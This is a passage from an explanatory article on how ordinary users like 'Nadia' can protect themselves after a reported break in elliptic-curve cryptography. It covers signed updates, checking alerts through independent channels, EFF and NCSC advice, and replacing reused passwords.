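In all three cases Nadia could trust the updates, because her phone installs one only if it has a valid digital signature from the maker. Scribner mentions these checks in answer to a reader who asked whether automatic updates might give hackers another way in. But a break in elliptic curves could well affect both signatures and key agreement. If an attacker could forge the maker's signature, malicious software could pass as an update, and Nadia would install it on the guide's advice.

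Checking the alert would then be more important, but also harder, because a forger who controlled a café's Wi-Fi could also show Nadia a convincing copy of her bank's website or a news site. She would need a channel that doesn't depend on digital signatures, such as a bank branch, a television broadcast or the phone number on her card. Before installing anything, she should also use such a channel to find out how the phone's maker is delivering safe updates.

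An attacker who can forge a signature still has to get a file onto Nadia's phone, either by intercepting the phone's connection to the maker or by persuading her to download the file. Using the phone's own update menu on a home network would therefore still be much safer than following a link in a message. It might make sense to pause automatic updates for a few days, but only if the maker says so, since scammers would also like people to turn them off.

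Devices need an update that lets them check a new kind of signature before the old kind is broken. A phone that can check only the old kind must use it to verify that update. If old signatures can already be forged, the phone can't distinguish the maker's update from a fake, and the owner may have to take the phone to a shop. This is a strong reason to install updates promptly now, even when they don't seem to add anything useful.

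### What users cannot do alone

Nadia can't install the hybrid on the shop's server or replace her bank's certificate, and she often can't easily find out which methods a company uses. The EFF wants large websites, especially business infrastructure providers such as Microsoft and Slack, to publish the status of their encryption in transit so that users can make informed decisions. It expects many smaller websites to get upgrades through tools that update automatically, but that still leaves a large number of small sites. The EFF says nobody will know exactly which ones are at risk until more details are public.

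Organisations can at least prepare for another change of algorithm. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, published on 3 December, says that cryptography is developing faster than they are used to and that their approach has to keep pace. Households can do something similar by owning devices that still receive updates. *AI 找到的格密碼攻擊與 NSA 加速後量子轉換的要求* (2026), the Chinese edition of the article that recommends Tor Browser, passes on the same cryptographer's advice to ordinary readers to make sure everything they have can be updated. That may mean replacing an old phone or router sooner than planned, which is the only part of the advice likely to cost much.

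Otherwise the advice includes little for people to do today beyond installing updates. Replacing reused passwords is worth an evening, because thieves regularly steal passwords from websites without breaking any encryption. Switching to a different messaging app now is worthwhile mainly for people whose conversations have to stay private for many years.
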